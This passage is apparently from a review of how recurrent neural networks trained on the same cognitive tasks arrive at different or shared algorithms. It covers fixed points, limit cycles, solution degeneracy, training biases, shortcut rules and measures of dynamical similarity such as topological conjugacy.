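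In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines from trained networks and proved that they perform addition, multiplication and the simulation of any Turing machine correctly for inputs of every length. The networks move around an unlimited grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time, and learn by imitating the recorded actions of a handwritten program. Some networks trained to add numbers of up to three digits passed every test on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. To extract a machine, they grouped hidden states less than a distance ε apart. If the same group and symbol led to conflicting results, they halved ε and started again.

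Testing alone could not have established this. The correct program has 11 states, but Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that adds all numbers of up to three digits correctly and stops too early on some longer ones. The a + b − 2 rule gives the length of test sequences needed for ordinary finite automata of known size, but they proved that no algorithm can always calculate a sufficient length for machines that can use an unlimited grid.

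The proofs apply to the extracted machines. For the original network, they also require that no further run would change the extracted transitions. In one example, the transitions stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports this assumption without proving it. For a variant whose hidden state is a list of probabilities, Papazov and colleagues give a numerical condition:

μ > ε + 2ρ

In this condition, μ is the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other when the hidden state is exact, ε is the most the hidden state can depart from its exact value, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. If μ is 0.9, ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.001, the network always chooses the correct action. But the hidden state has to stay within ε of its exact value for inputs of every length, and Papazov and colleagues could check this only on finite runs.

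## How often do networks trained on the same task learn different algorithms?

Some of the networks that Brennan and colleagues trained on the original monkey stimuli merged 20 with 40, while others merged 10 with 40. Measuring how common such differences are requires training many networks on the same task and comparing their dynamics. Two groups have done this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs mostly had the same arrangement of fixed points on a given task. In 2021, Turner and colleagues found several qualitatively different solutions to each of three tasks, even among networks with the same design and training settings.

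### Evidence for a shared solution

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, generating a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input, and a version of Mante and colleagues' context-dependent task. In this version, the network reports the running total of one noisy input and ignores another.

They trained vanilla networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design with one gate per unit. They combined each design with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the resulting 96 configurations with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

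They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis. This method keeps the directions that account for about 95 per cent of the variance in each network's activity, then finds the linear transformation that makes the two networks' responses to the same inputs as strongly correlated as possible. By this measure, networks differed systematically with design and activation function on all three tasks.

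They then compared the arrangement of fixed points, which they call the computational scaffold (Brennan and colleagues use that phrase for the pattern of splits and merges). For the flip-flop, they measured the distance between the networks' graphs of fixed points and transition probabilities. The graphs varied far less across designs than the geometry did. A representative network had eight stable fixed points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. Three independent one-bit memories would produce this pattern. Each has two stable points with an unstable one between them, so together they have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 with no unstable direction, 12 with one, 6 with two and 1 with three.

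The sine-wave networks generally worked like the one that Sussillo and Barak analysed, with one unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation for each input frequency. In the context-dependent task, every design produced an approximate line attractor. The vanilla networks added up the evidence along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks used many such directions. However, the layout of the fixed points along these lines differed with the activation function.

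The flip-flop comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded any network whose number differed from the most common one. This removed less than 10 per cent of the networks, so the agreement among the rest is still impressive, but the discarded networks are the ones most likely to have had a different solution. Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit network, with 26 fixed points and extra saddles, doesn't fit the pattern of 27 either.

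Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote of "hints of universality". The 2026 review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* makes a stronger claim, citing their survey as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. The survey didn't test for equivalence in the strict sense of topological conjugacy, and it covered only three tasks.

### Two ways to reproduce an interval

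Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In delayed discrimination, which resembles the vibration task, the network receives two pulses of different sizes and reports which was larger. In interval discrimination, it reports which of two time intervals was longer. In interval reproduction, it receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait the same number of steps before producing a "Go" pulse. They sampled the training trials randomly from the whole range of each task, so the trials had no systematic gap like the one in the monkey stimuli.

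Interval reproduction shows most clearly how two algorithms can get the same training score. In one network, the state follows the same path after Ready as after Set, and this path leads to the region that produces the Go pulse. The network in effect starts counting down at Ready, and Set changes the time remaining. Suppose the whole path takes 60 steps. If Set arrives after 40 steps, the state is 20 steps from the end, and the Set pulse has to move it back to 40 steps from the end.

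If Set arrives too late, this network should reach the end of the path and produce Go without it. Turner and colleagues saw this when they used intervals longer than those in training. The network produced Go at a fixed time after Ready, before Set had arrived.

In another network, the state moves along an almost circular path between Ready and Set. Set then sends it to a separate region, where the network times the second interval. Tests with longer intervals showed that the circular path leads to a limit cycle, so the state keeps circling until Set arrives. The network's record of elapsed time should therefore repeat. If one circuit takes 80 steps, the state after 110 steps is about where it was after 30, so the Go pulse should come about 30 steps after Set instead of 110.

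The delayed discrimination networks also varied. Some stored the size of the first pulse at a slow point and others as a limit cycle, with a different point or cycle for each size. Because the delay varied during training, the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, but the limit-cycle networks still learned to compare the pulses correctly. Their outputs did not oscillate on trials like those in training, but began to with larger pulses and longer delays.

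In interval discrimination, networks again differed in their activity and in their responses to longer intervals, but Turner and colleagues found the relation between the two less clear. So even when trajectories visibly differ, it isn't always obvious how the networks' errors will differ.

### Reducing each network to a graph

To count the types of solution, Turner and colleagues needed a description they could compute for all 400 networks, so they reduced each one to what they call a reduced-dynamics graph. A list of fixed points would leave out much of what matters in timing tasks, where the network computes while its state is moving.

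The procedure starts by running the network without input and recording the states it passes through. It then applies the task's input pulses at appropriate points along this path and runs the network from each resulting state until the activity repeats or nearly stops. Each run adds a branch to the graph. Where a new branch converges with an old one, the procedure joins them. To detect convergence, it divides the distance between two states by their average speed:

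score = 2 |h₁ − h₂| / (q₁ + q₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the states, and q₁ and q₂ are the distances they move in one step. Two states that are 0.02 apart and each move 0.1 per step have a score of 0.2, meaning the gap is a fifth of the distance each state moves in one step. The procedure joins two branches if the score stays below a threshold over successive steps.

Local rules then compress the graph, a few nodes at a time. Each remaining node stands for regions of state space that have the same output and the same past and future in terms of inputs. An edge stands for either the passage of time without input or a particular input pulse. In the countdown network's graph, the edge for Set leads from a node back to itself because the pulse returns the state to the same path. Another route reaches Go without passing through Set. In the circling network's graph, an edge for the passage of time leads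 from a node back to itself and represents the limit cycle.

These graphs resemble the minimal automata of the previous section but leave out more. They don't record how long the network spends between nodes, so an interval-reproduction graph can't show that the second interval equals the first. Turner and colleagues also supplied inputs only in orders that the task allows, such as one Ready and one Set per trial. The number of types depends partly on the compression rules and the threshold, since a lower threshold generally gives a more detailed graph.

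With these choices, four graphs covered 93 per cent of the 400 vanilla networks trained on interval reproduction. Turner and colleagues also trained 400 GRUs and 400 LSTMs on this task. The table gives the number of common types in each set of networks and the share of the set they covered.

| Task | Design | Common types | Share of networks | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interval reproduction | Vanilla | 4 | 93% | 0.37 |
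| Interval reproduction | GRU | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction | LSTM | 5 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Delayed discrimination | Vanilla | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination | Vanilla | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa for predicting a network's type from its activity on trained stimuli. Kappa is 0 if the predictions are no better than chance and 1 if they are perfect. Turner and colleagues summarised the activity with features such as the curvature and speed of trajectories and the angle between the paths in different parts of the trial. They trained a classifier on 90 per cent of the networks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. The value of 0.37 for vanilla networks on interval reproduction is modest. If chance alone gave 40 per cent correct predictions, a kappa of 0.37 would mean that about 62 per cent were correct.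 The other values are higher but still far from perfect.

The classifier did poorly partly because it often confused the two most common interval-reproduction types, which behave similarly until after the Go pulse. Networks of these two types arguably reproduce the interval by the same algorithm and differ only in what they do afterwards. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that the features were somewhat arbitrary. A low kappa therefore shows only that these features didn't capture enough of the necessary information, which the trained activity may still contain.

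The mix of types depended partly on the design of the units. Some types appeared in all three designs, but the most common type among GRUs didn't occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks. Turner and colleagues didn't vary other settings systematically. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) later did so with 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*.

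### Four ways to hold a memory

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, found comparable variety in a memory task. Their 1,000-unit networks received two stimuli in sequence, each a noisy signal derived from images of a handwritten digit. A delay followed each stimulus, and at the end the network had to report the sum of the two digits. To identify the mechanism, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each trial at the end of a delay and let the network run on without input.

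Of the 1,524 networks, 703 stored each memory at its own stable fixed point, so the state stayed where it was. In 534 others, the state eventually drifted to the same fixed point whatever the stimulus. These networks held the memory in the slow approach to that point, while the state's position still depended on the stimulus. In 182 networks the state approached a limit cycle, and in the remaining 105 it approached either a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus.

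All these networks could do the task, but longer delays and noisier stimuli separated them:

| Mechanism | Share of networks | Longer delay | Noise added to first stimulus |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A fixed point for each memory | 46% | No effect | Fails after moderate noise |
| Slow approach to a shared fixed point | 35% | Gradually forgets | Tolerates strong noise |
| Limit cycle | 12% | Forgets | Tolerates strong noise |
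| Mixed | 7% | Forgets | Tolerates strong noise |

The performance of the networks in the second row began to fall only when the extra delay was about as long as the original one. Their resistance to noise is more surprising, since stable fixed points normally undo small disturbances. But noise in a stimulus keeps pushing the state throughout the stimulus. In a network with several memory fixed points, it can push the state into the wrong basin, and the dynamics then preserve the error. A network with one shared fixed point has no competing memory basin for the state to enter.

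Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the networks' initial connections and feedback weights, and these settings affected which mechanism emerged. Different settings would have given different percentages, so the reported ones aren't natural rates.

### Cancelling a rhythm or suppressing it

In a more recent example, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trained 20 networks of 100 units each to produce an oscillation in one of four frequency bands, selected by a brief input pulse. The output was the average activity of all the units, so switching from the 8–13 Hz band to the 14–29 Hz band meant removing the slower rhythm from this average. Seven networks did so by suppressing the slower rhythm in the individual units. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at the slower frequency but out of step with one another, so their contributions cancelled.

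If two units oscillate at 10 Hz with equal strength but half a cycle apart, their oscillations cancel. One unit is always as far above its mean as the other is below it, so their average is constant. In one of the 13 networks, the slower oscillation was on average almost twice as strong in the individual units after the switch as before, but it had almost disappeared from the output.

The two kinds of network should respond differently to damage, although a coarse description would treat them alike because both read a pulse and then maintain the selected rhythm. In a network that cancels the slower rhythm, silencing a few units could upset the cancellation and bring that rhythm back into the output. This would not happen in a network that had suppressed the slower rhythm, because it would no longer be present.

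### Why the surveys disagree

Turner and colleagues call their results only "superficially opposite" to those of the 2019 survey. They think the difference is probably due to the choice of tasks and to their use of inputs unlike those in training. Their data support the first reason more than the second.

They also trained vanilla networks on the context-dependent task from the 2019 survey, and all of them formed an approximate line attractor, as the survey suggests they would. They then tested the networks on five kinds of specially designed input. In each, the relevant evidence added up to zero, so any nonzero final output was an error. The errors varied considerably in size, even among networks with very low training error, but no qualitatively different solution appeared. The two groups therefore agree on this task, and unusual inputs alone did not produce the disagreement.

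Unusual inputs may still matter for other tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues didn't test their flip-flop and sine-wave networks outside the training range, so they could have missed differences in behaviour there. But some of the variety in the 2021 survey, such as the slow points and limit cycles in delayed discrimination, was already visible on trained trials. The method of comparison also matters. The 2019 survey compared fixed points and excluded flip-flop networks with an unusual number of them, whereas two networks can have different reduced-dynamics graphs because of what they do after the trial's response.

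It is less clear which property of a task allows several solutions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it depends on when the network has to give an informative output. The three tasks of the 2019 survey require one throughout the trial, while their own tasks require one only at the end. The conjecture is plausible, because a flip-flop network must output all three bits at every step, so it has to keep them in a form the readout can always use. A network that gives its output only at the end can store the information in any form, as long as it can convert it in time. Turner and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would be to train networks on the same task under both requirements and compare the number of solutions.

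The other studies give the conjecture mixed support. Ghazizadeh and Ching found that the slow-approach mechanism emerged only when they restricted the training error to the delays and the response. That fits the conjecture, but networks were hard to train without the restriction, so the comparison is weak. Their networks also had to keep an additional readout constant during each delay, and four mechanisms still emerged. The rhythm-switching networks had to produce the right output for almost the whole trial and still divided into two groups, but their training specified only the frequency band, not the output's value at each moment. It may therefore matter how precisely the task fixes the output, as well as for how long.

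Networks trained on the same task can show little variety even when the task allows many solutions, because training may reach only some of them. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a linear network that must recall a number at one moment after a delay. An enormous range of weights meets this requirement, but ordinary training from small initial weights finds one simple kind of solution.

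The reverse can happen on the flip-flop, where the output must be right throughout. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from five trained 64-unit networks, each with the usual eight stable fixed points. They repeatedly changed the weights a little in directions that hardly affected the output, then corrected any error this introduced. In one resulting network, the eight fixed points had disappeared. The state instead kept moving within eight separate regions, one for each memory, mostly in directions that don't affect the readout. When they steered the changes toward solutions as different as possible from the original, the number of fixed points also changed.

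All of these networks had an accuracy above 99.9 per cent. Under harder conditions, one recovered less well from disturbances and another lost its memory during long gaps between pulses. But ten networks that Huang and colleagues trained independently in the ordinary way had activity much like the original's. The flip-flop task therefore doesn't require eight fixed points, and the agreement in the 2019 survey must be partly due to the training method.

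The same may be true of the context-dependent task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* cites work by Pagan and colleagues, in which a large population of trained networks covered only one small region of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from animals. If so, training more networks in the same way would give a more precise estimate of that region without revealing the solutions outside it.

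## What determines which algorithm a network learns?

Training many networks under the same conditions shows which solutions those conditions favour. To find out why, researchers have to vary the conditions. In a 2025 study of 3,400 networks, Huang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task, how far training reshapes a network's activity, the number of units and the penalties on the weights. Other researchers have varied the stimuli, the activation function or the training objective. Some of these choices determine whether a trained network can still use a shortcut, while others only affect how much the networks differ from one another.

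### Variation in behaviour, dynamics and weights

Huang and colleagues used the flip-flop, sine-wave and delayed discrimination tasks and added path integration, in which the network receives a direction and a speed at each step and must output the position of a moving point. For each condition they trained 50 vanilla networks, usually with 128 units, from different random starting weights.

They stopped training soon after the mean squared error fell below a threshold: 0.001 for the flip-flop, 0.01 for delayed discrimination and 0.05 for the other two tasks. Otherwise, networks might have differed merely because some had learned the task better. The final errors within a condition still had a standard deviation of 1 to 18 per cent of the mean, but this variation did not follow the trends described below.

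They then measured solution degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay in delayed discrimination, or of the whole trial in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the distances between all pairs of networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares how activity changes from one step to the next. For weights, they renumbered the units of one network to match another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weight matrices.

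| What increases | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of input–output channels | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Length of the delay | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Number of required outputs | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Strength of feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Number of units | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

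Adding channels makes a task harder by requiring the network to do several copies of it at once, as when a flip-flop network has to store more bits. Huang and colleagues lengthened the delay only in delayed discrimination, the one task that needs a long memory. They estimate that the correct output in this task depends on about 25 steps of history, compared with one or two in the other tasks. They also added an auxiliary objective to delayed discrimination, requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign. The network formed additional line attractors.

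They compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units on every task and tried other sizes between 32 and 512 on the flip-flop task. The sparsity penalty pushes individual weights toward zero, and the low-rank penalty pushes the weight matrix toward acting along only a few directions.

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity. A network with little feature learning, said to be in the lazy regime, builds its output mostly from the random activity patterns it started with. These patterns differ between random seeds, so the trained networks differ too. Huang and colleagues controlled feature learning with a number γ, dividing the network's output by γ and multiplying the learning rate by it. With a larger γ, the same internal activity produces a smaller output, so the activity has to change more for the output to reach its target.

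They held γ fixed when comparing network sizes because larger networks otherwise tend to learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics vary more. Adding units in ordinary training may therefore not make networks' dynamics more similar. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* develops a mathematical theory in which the strength of feature learning is likewise an adjustable parameter. The theory covers generalisation over time and a phase transition to low-dimensional dynamics.

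### Why dynamics converge while weights diverge

The effect of task difficulty on dynamics fits the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed before there was much direct evidence for it. Under this principle, a harder task has fewer possible solutions because each solution must meet more requirements. The two-unit linear example of Turner and colleagues shows why. One training example fixes only one column of the two-step matrix A. A second example that starts at (0, 1) fixes the other column, so all successful networks must then agree after two steps from every starting state.

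The weights can still differ, because the same dynamics can run along different directions in state space. Consider two linear networks of two units, each of which keeps a fraction λ of its activity per step along one direction and none along the perpendicular one. Their weight matrices are

W₁ = [λ, 0; 0, 0]
W₂ = [λ/2, λ/2; λ/2, λ/2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first network keeps its activity in one unit, and the second spreads it equally over both. Rotating the state space by 45 degrees turns one network into the other, so a measure that ignores rotations, as DSA does, treats their dynamics as identical. But the distance between the weight matrices is λ, and renumbering the units does not reduce it. If training raises λ from 0.1 to 0.9, the weights end up nine times as far apart, while the dynamics match throughout.

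Something similar seems to happen in the larger networks. Huang and colleagues found that adding channels made the weights move further from their starting values on every task. When they raised γ without changing the task, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike, which suggests feature learning is at least part of the cause. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the weight settings that solve a harder task lie further apart.

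Feature learning had the opposite effect on behaviour. With a larger γ, the networks' errors on longer trials varied more, and in three of the four tasks they were also larger on average. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks overfit the training trials. They computed the distances between dynamics only on those trials, so the greater similarity was shown only there. Two networks can follow similar trajectories for 100 steps and then diverge.

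The behavioural measure is also weak evidence of how networks handle untrained stimulus combinations, because doubling a delay tests how long a memory lasts. A network that merges the vibration frequencies 20 and 40 could still answer every training pair correctly after a delay of any length. Even a test on new pairs would miss some differences between networks if it used only the standard deviation of the total error. Networks that merge 20 with 40 might make as many mistakes as networks that merge 10 with 40, but on different pairs, and the standard deviation would then be zero. It would also be zero if all 50 networks learned the same shortcut.

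### The preference for simple solutions

Some of the agreement between networks comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Networks trained this way tend to use a few low-dimensional structures, such as fixed points and limit cycles, and to reuse them where possible. Researchers call this a simplicity bias.

A small model shows one way in which it can arise. Suppose the output is the sum of two pathways, each with two weights in series:

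output = 2a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The target is 1, and either pathway could produce it alone. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pathway, so each pathway grows in proportion to its current size. The first grows twice as fast as the second. If all four weights start at 0.01, the first pathway removes almost all the error while the second is still tiny, and it ends up supplying 99.3 per cent of the output. If they start at 0.5, the first pathway supplies only about 70 per cent. The error does not favour using only one pathway, but training from small weights leaves the second almost unused.

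But small starting weights cannot be the whole explanation. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks on each of three tasks, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 networks trained on context-dependent integration learned the usual line attractors, even though the largest scale was 150 times the smallest.

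### Training networks to be different

To look for solutions that ordinary training misses, Qian and Pehlevan first trained a reference network, then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty:

loss = task error + λS

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear formula can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's activity. S is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the formula has no predictive power. Before calculating S, they removed the part of each network's activity that determines its output, because that part must match in two networks that give the same correct answers. They then trained a third network with a penalty for similarity to both the reference network and the second one.

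The penalty depends on which network is used to predict the other. Suppose the new network copies the reference solution in 10 dimensions and adds equally strong but irrelevant activity in 90 others. Predicting the new network from the reference would explain only 10 per cent of the variance, so the copy would look like a new solution. Predicting the reference from the new network gives a score of 1, so the penalty applies in full.

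On context-dependent integration, the second network's activity oscillated instead of moving along a line of fixed points. Its trajectories in the two contexts differed in shape rather than in location in state space. A linear classifier could easily decode the context from the standard networks' activity, but a nonlinear classifier was needed to reach similar accuracy on the second network.

On the 3-bit flip-flop, the second network's activity oscillated around two groups of unstable fixed points, and the network had no stable fixed points at the eight memories. The third network had a fixed point at each memory, but none attracted nearby states. A fixed-point search that ignored stability would therefore have made the third network look much more conventional than it was.

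The remaining task was to remember an angle through a delay and then report it. The standard networks held the angle at a fixed position on a ring of slow points. In the second network, the trajectories for all the angles rotated together during the delay and kept their order, so the direction that encoded the angle rotated too.

These differences affected performance. The standard networks usually did better under the training conditions. On context-dependent integration, the third network moderately outperformed them when the input was very noisy, and it also worked on longer trials. On the angle task, the second network did much better when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high, but much worse when that share was low. The third network never beat the standard ones on this task, and Qian and Pehlevan think it simply learned the task less well.

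Other solutions exist, so ordinary training must be part of the reason networks learn the line attractors, the ring, and the flip-flop's eight stable fixed points. We can't infer from these alternatives how often another training method, or an animal's learning, would produce a different solution. All three tasks also normally lead to attractors, and Qian and Pehlevan leave timing tasks, where standard solutions already vary, for later work.

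### Frequent stimuli and noise

The training stimuli affect the algorithm even when they contain no gap like the one in the vibration pairs. Xiong and Wei (2022), in *Optimal encoding of prior information in noisy working memory systems*, trained networks of 128 units to remember the orientation of a bar. The networks formed something close to a continuous ring of fixed points when there was little noise, and developed more clearly separate attractors as the noise or delay during training increased.

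Separate attractors stop a memory from drifting but shift it to the nearest stored value. With six attractors spaced 30 degrees apart, the shift is at most 15 degrees, and its root mean square is 8.7 degrees if all orientations are equally common. Six attractors therefore reduce the error if noise would otherwise move the memory by a typical 12 degrees during the delay, but increase it if noise would move the memory by only 3 degrees.

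When some orientations were more common than others in training, the attractors concentrated around the common ones. Xiong and Wei then tested the networks with all orientations equally common, and in most cases errors were significantly smaller for the orientations that had been common in training. Two rare orientations that drift to the same attractor merge into one memory. A network that had to compare either one with a later stimulus could then fail on particular pairs, even if every pair had occasionally appeared in training.

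### The activation function

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found that a unit's activation function, which engineers often choose for convenience, can change how a network selects relevant information. They trained networks of 100 units with ReLU, tanh or a sigmoid function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. For each function, they trained 100 networks in which every unit had to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and 100 without this restriction. The main task was a version of context-dependent decision-making with motion and colour evidence.

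To identify the mechanism, they fitted a much smaller network, called a latent circuit, to the activity and outputs of each of the ten best networks of each kind. The circuits reproduced 95 to 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs and, on average, 71 to 92 per cent of the variance in the activity. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context signal inhibits the units that represent irrelevant evidence. In the tanh circuits, it pushes these units so close to their maximum that more input hardly changes them. It also pushes the units that represent relevant evidence toward their minimum, from which input can raise them.

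Simple numbers show why the two mechanisms fail differently. Suppose an irrelevant ReLU unit receives an inhibition of 1.5. Its activity is then

max(0, s − 1.5)

for an irrelevant stimulus of strength s. It is zero for any stimulus up to 1.5, but a stimulus of 3 produces an activity of 1.5, which can affect the choice. Now suppose the context signal gives an irrelevant tanh unit an input of 2. Its activity is already 0.964, so no positive stimulus, however strong, can raise it by more than 0.036. A relevant tanh unit that starts from an input of −2 rises by 0.20 for a stimulus of 1 and by 1.73 for a stimulus of 3.

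Tolmachev and Engel tested this prediction with irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. These stimuli biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks. The tanh networks were probably protected because the inputs in this task were never negative. A sufficiently negative input would bring an irrelevant tanh unit down from its maximum and could bias these networks' choices too.

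The result also limits what fixed-point diagrams can establish. In their 2019 survey, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the activation function affected the layout of fixed points more than it affected the connections between them. Tolmachev and Engel argue that differences in layout can reflect different circuits, so networks with matching diagrams may still respond differently to new inputs. On two other tasks, representations also differed between activation functions, but Tolmachev and Engel did not fit latent circuits for those tasks.

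The activation function matters partly because it determines what a single unit can do. A tanh unit that excites itself with weight 2 has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96, and can store one bit. A ReLU unit cannot do this alone. Its activity decays to zero if the weight is below 1 and grows without limit if the weight is above 1, so ReLU networks need several units to store a bit.

Comparisons of individual units can exaggerate such differences. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks with either tanh or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Separate functions were visible in individual units of the softplus networks, but in the tanh networks they became clear only when the analysis used combinations of units. A tanh network may therefore look less organised only because its functions do not correspond to single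 units. The different responses to strong irrelevant stimuli are better evidence of different algorithms, because they don't depend on how one describes the units.

The type of training feedback can also matter. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks on the same decision tasks either by rewarding them or by showing them the correct outputs. They report that the two methods led to fundamentally different solutions.

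### Ruling out a shortcut

A training set rules out a known shortcut only if it contains trials on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With the original vibration pairs, a network can merge 20 with 40 without getting any training trial wrong. Adding the pair (40, 25) changes this, because 25 requires "greater" after 20 and "less" after 40. If the resulting seven pairs are equally common, a network with this merge can answer at most six of them correctly, or 86 per cent. Adding (40, 15) as well rules out merging 10 with 40. Brennan and colleagues changed the training pairs for the same reason, and their control network answered all the new pairs correctly. Even with both additions, seven of the 15 possible combinations remain untrained, so the network could still have learned another rule that fails on them.

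Making the task harder does not necessarily have this effect. Suppose the network must also report the size of the difference, as in the auxiliary objective of Huang and colleagues, but still sees only the original six pairs. After merging 20 with 40, it can memorise a difference of −5 for an F2 of 15, +5 for 25, −10 for 30 and +10 for 50. The shortcut still works, although the extra output may make the networks more alike. Requiring the network to report F1 at the end of the delay would stop it from merging the two values before then, but it could still ignore F1 once F2 arrives.

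Other ways of making networks agree could even favour the shortcut. With three independent channels, a network that keeps all three values of F1 apart needs 27 combinations of memories, while one that merges two values in each channel needs only eight. Longer delays and more noise may also favour storing fewer values, as in the orientation networks. A low-rank penalty might do the same if adding memory directions increases the penalty. Huang and colleagues didn't test these possibilities, and they leave open whether the factors they varied favour one type of solution when a task has several.

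A fall in the average distance between networks does not show which algorithm most of them learned. If 50 networks form two equal groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between groups, the average distance between pairs is 0.51. If 45 networks are in one group and five in the other, the average is 0.18. It is 0.18 whether those 45 compare the frequencies or use the shortcut.

Similarity-penalised training might help find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. One could train a reference network and a penalised one on the same stimulus pairs, then look for untrained pairs on which they disagree. Adding some of those pairs to the training set, with their correct answers, would eliminate whichever rule had failed on them. The method could still miss a shortcut that both networks share, and two networks can have very different activity yet give the same answers. Qian and Pehlevan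 tested their networks on noise and timing, so it remains to be shown whether the method helps find errors on untrained pairs.

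## How can one measure whether two networks use the same algorithm?

Which networks appear more alike depends on what researchers compare. The older measures compare geometry, meaning how the states each network passes through are arranged in state space when both networks receive the same inputs.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of unit activities in each network such that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Stretching or shearing either network's state space doesn't change the score. Procrustes analysis is stricter, because it allows only rotations and reflections:

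d(X, Y) = min ‖X − CY‖

X and Y list the states of the two networks, C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A third measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two tables, one for each network, of the pairwise similarities between that network's states.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) points out that Procrustes analysis and kernel alignment treat activity as static. Shuffling the time steps in the same way for both networks changes neither score, even though the dynamics determine the order of the states.

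Two networks with the same transition rule can therefore score as different. Suppose each network has one unit that halves its activity at every step. Because their input weights differ, three stimuli set the first unit's initial activity to 1, 2 and 3 and the second's to 3, 1 and 2. The canonical correlation between the networks is 0.5 at every step, although they follow the same rule.

Different rules can also produce the same states. A network that adds each input to its activity passes through 1, 2 and 3 if it receives 1, 1 and 1. A network that halves its activity before adding the input passes through the same values if it receives 1, 1.5 and 2. The two are identical under every geometric measure, but once the input stops, the first stays at 3 and the second decays to zero.

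### Topological conjugacy

Topological conjugacy compares the rules themselves. Let f be the rule that takes one network from each state to the next, and g the rule of the other. The two are conjugate if there is a continuous one-to-one relabelling h of states, with a continuous inverse, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Running the first network for a step and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling first and then running the second network.

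For example, let f(x) = x/2, g(y) = y/8 and h(x) = x³. Starting from 4, the first system goes to 2 and then 1. Relabelling 4 gives 64, and the second system goes from there to 8 and then 1, which are the cubes of 2 and 1. The equation holds for every start because (x/2)³ = x³/8.

Conjugacy is a natural candidate for "same computation" because it depends on which state follows which, not on how a network encodes its states. Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points, and stable fixed points correspond to stable fixed points. A network that stores one bit at two stable points therefore can't be conjugate to one in which all activity decays to a single point.

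As a definition of "same algorithm", though, conjugacy is too loose in some respects. It doesn't preserve rates of decay. Relabelling by the 69th power turns a system that keeps 99 per cent of its activity per step into one that keeps about 50 per cent, so a memory time of 99.5 steps becomes one of 1.4. Requiring h and its inverse to be smooth rules this out. The equation also contains no inputs or outputs. To include them, the same h would have to satisfy

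h(F(x, u)) = G(h(x), u)

for every input u, where F and G are the two networks' update rules, and the readouts would have to agree on corresponding states.

In other respects, conjugacy is too strict, because it covers every state, including those the network never visits during the task. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network had 26 fixed points, so it isn't conjugate to a network with the usual 27, even if the difference never affects a trial. A network of 64 units also can't be conjugate to one of 128 over their whole state spaces, because no relabelling of this kind exists between spaces of different dimension. One would have to restrict the comparison to lower-dimensional regions that both networks use.

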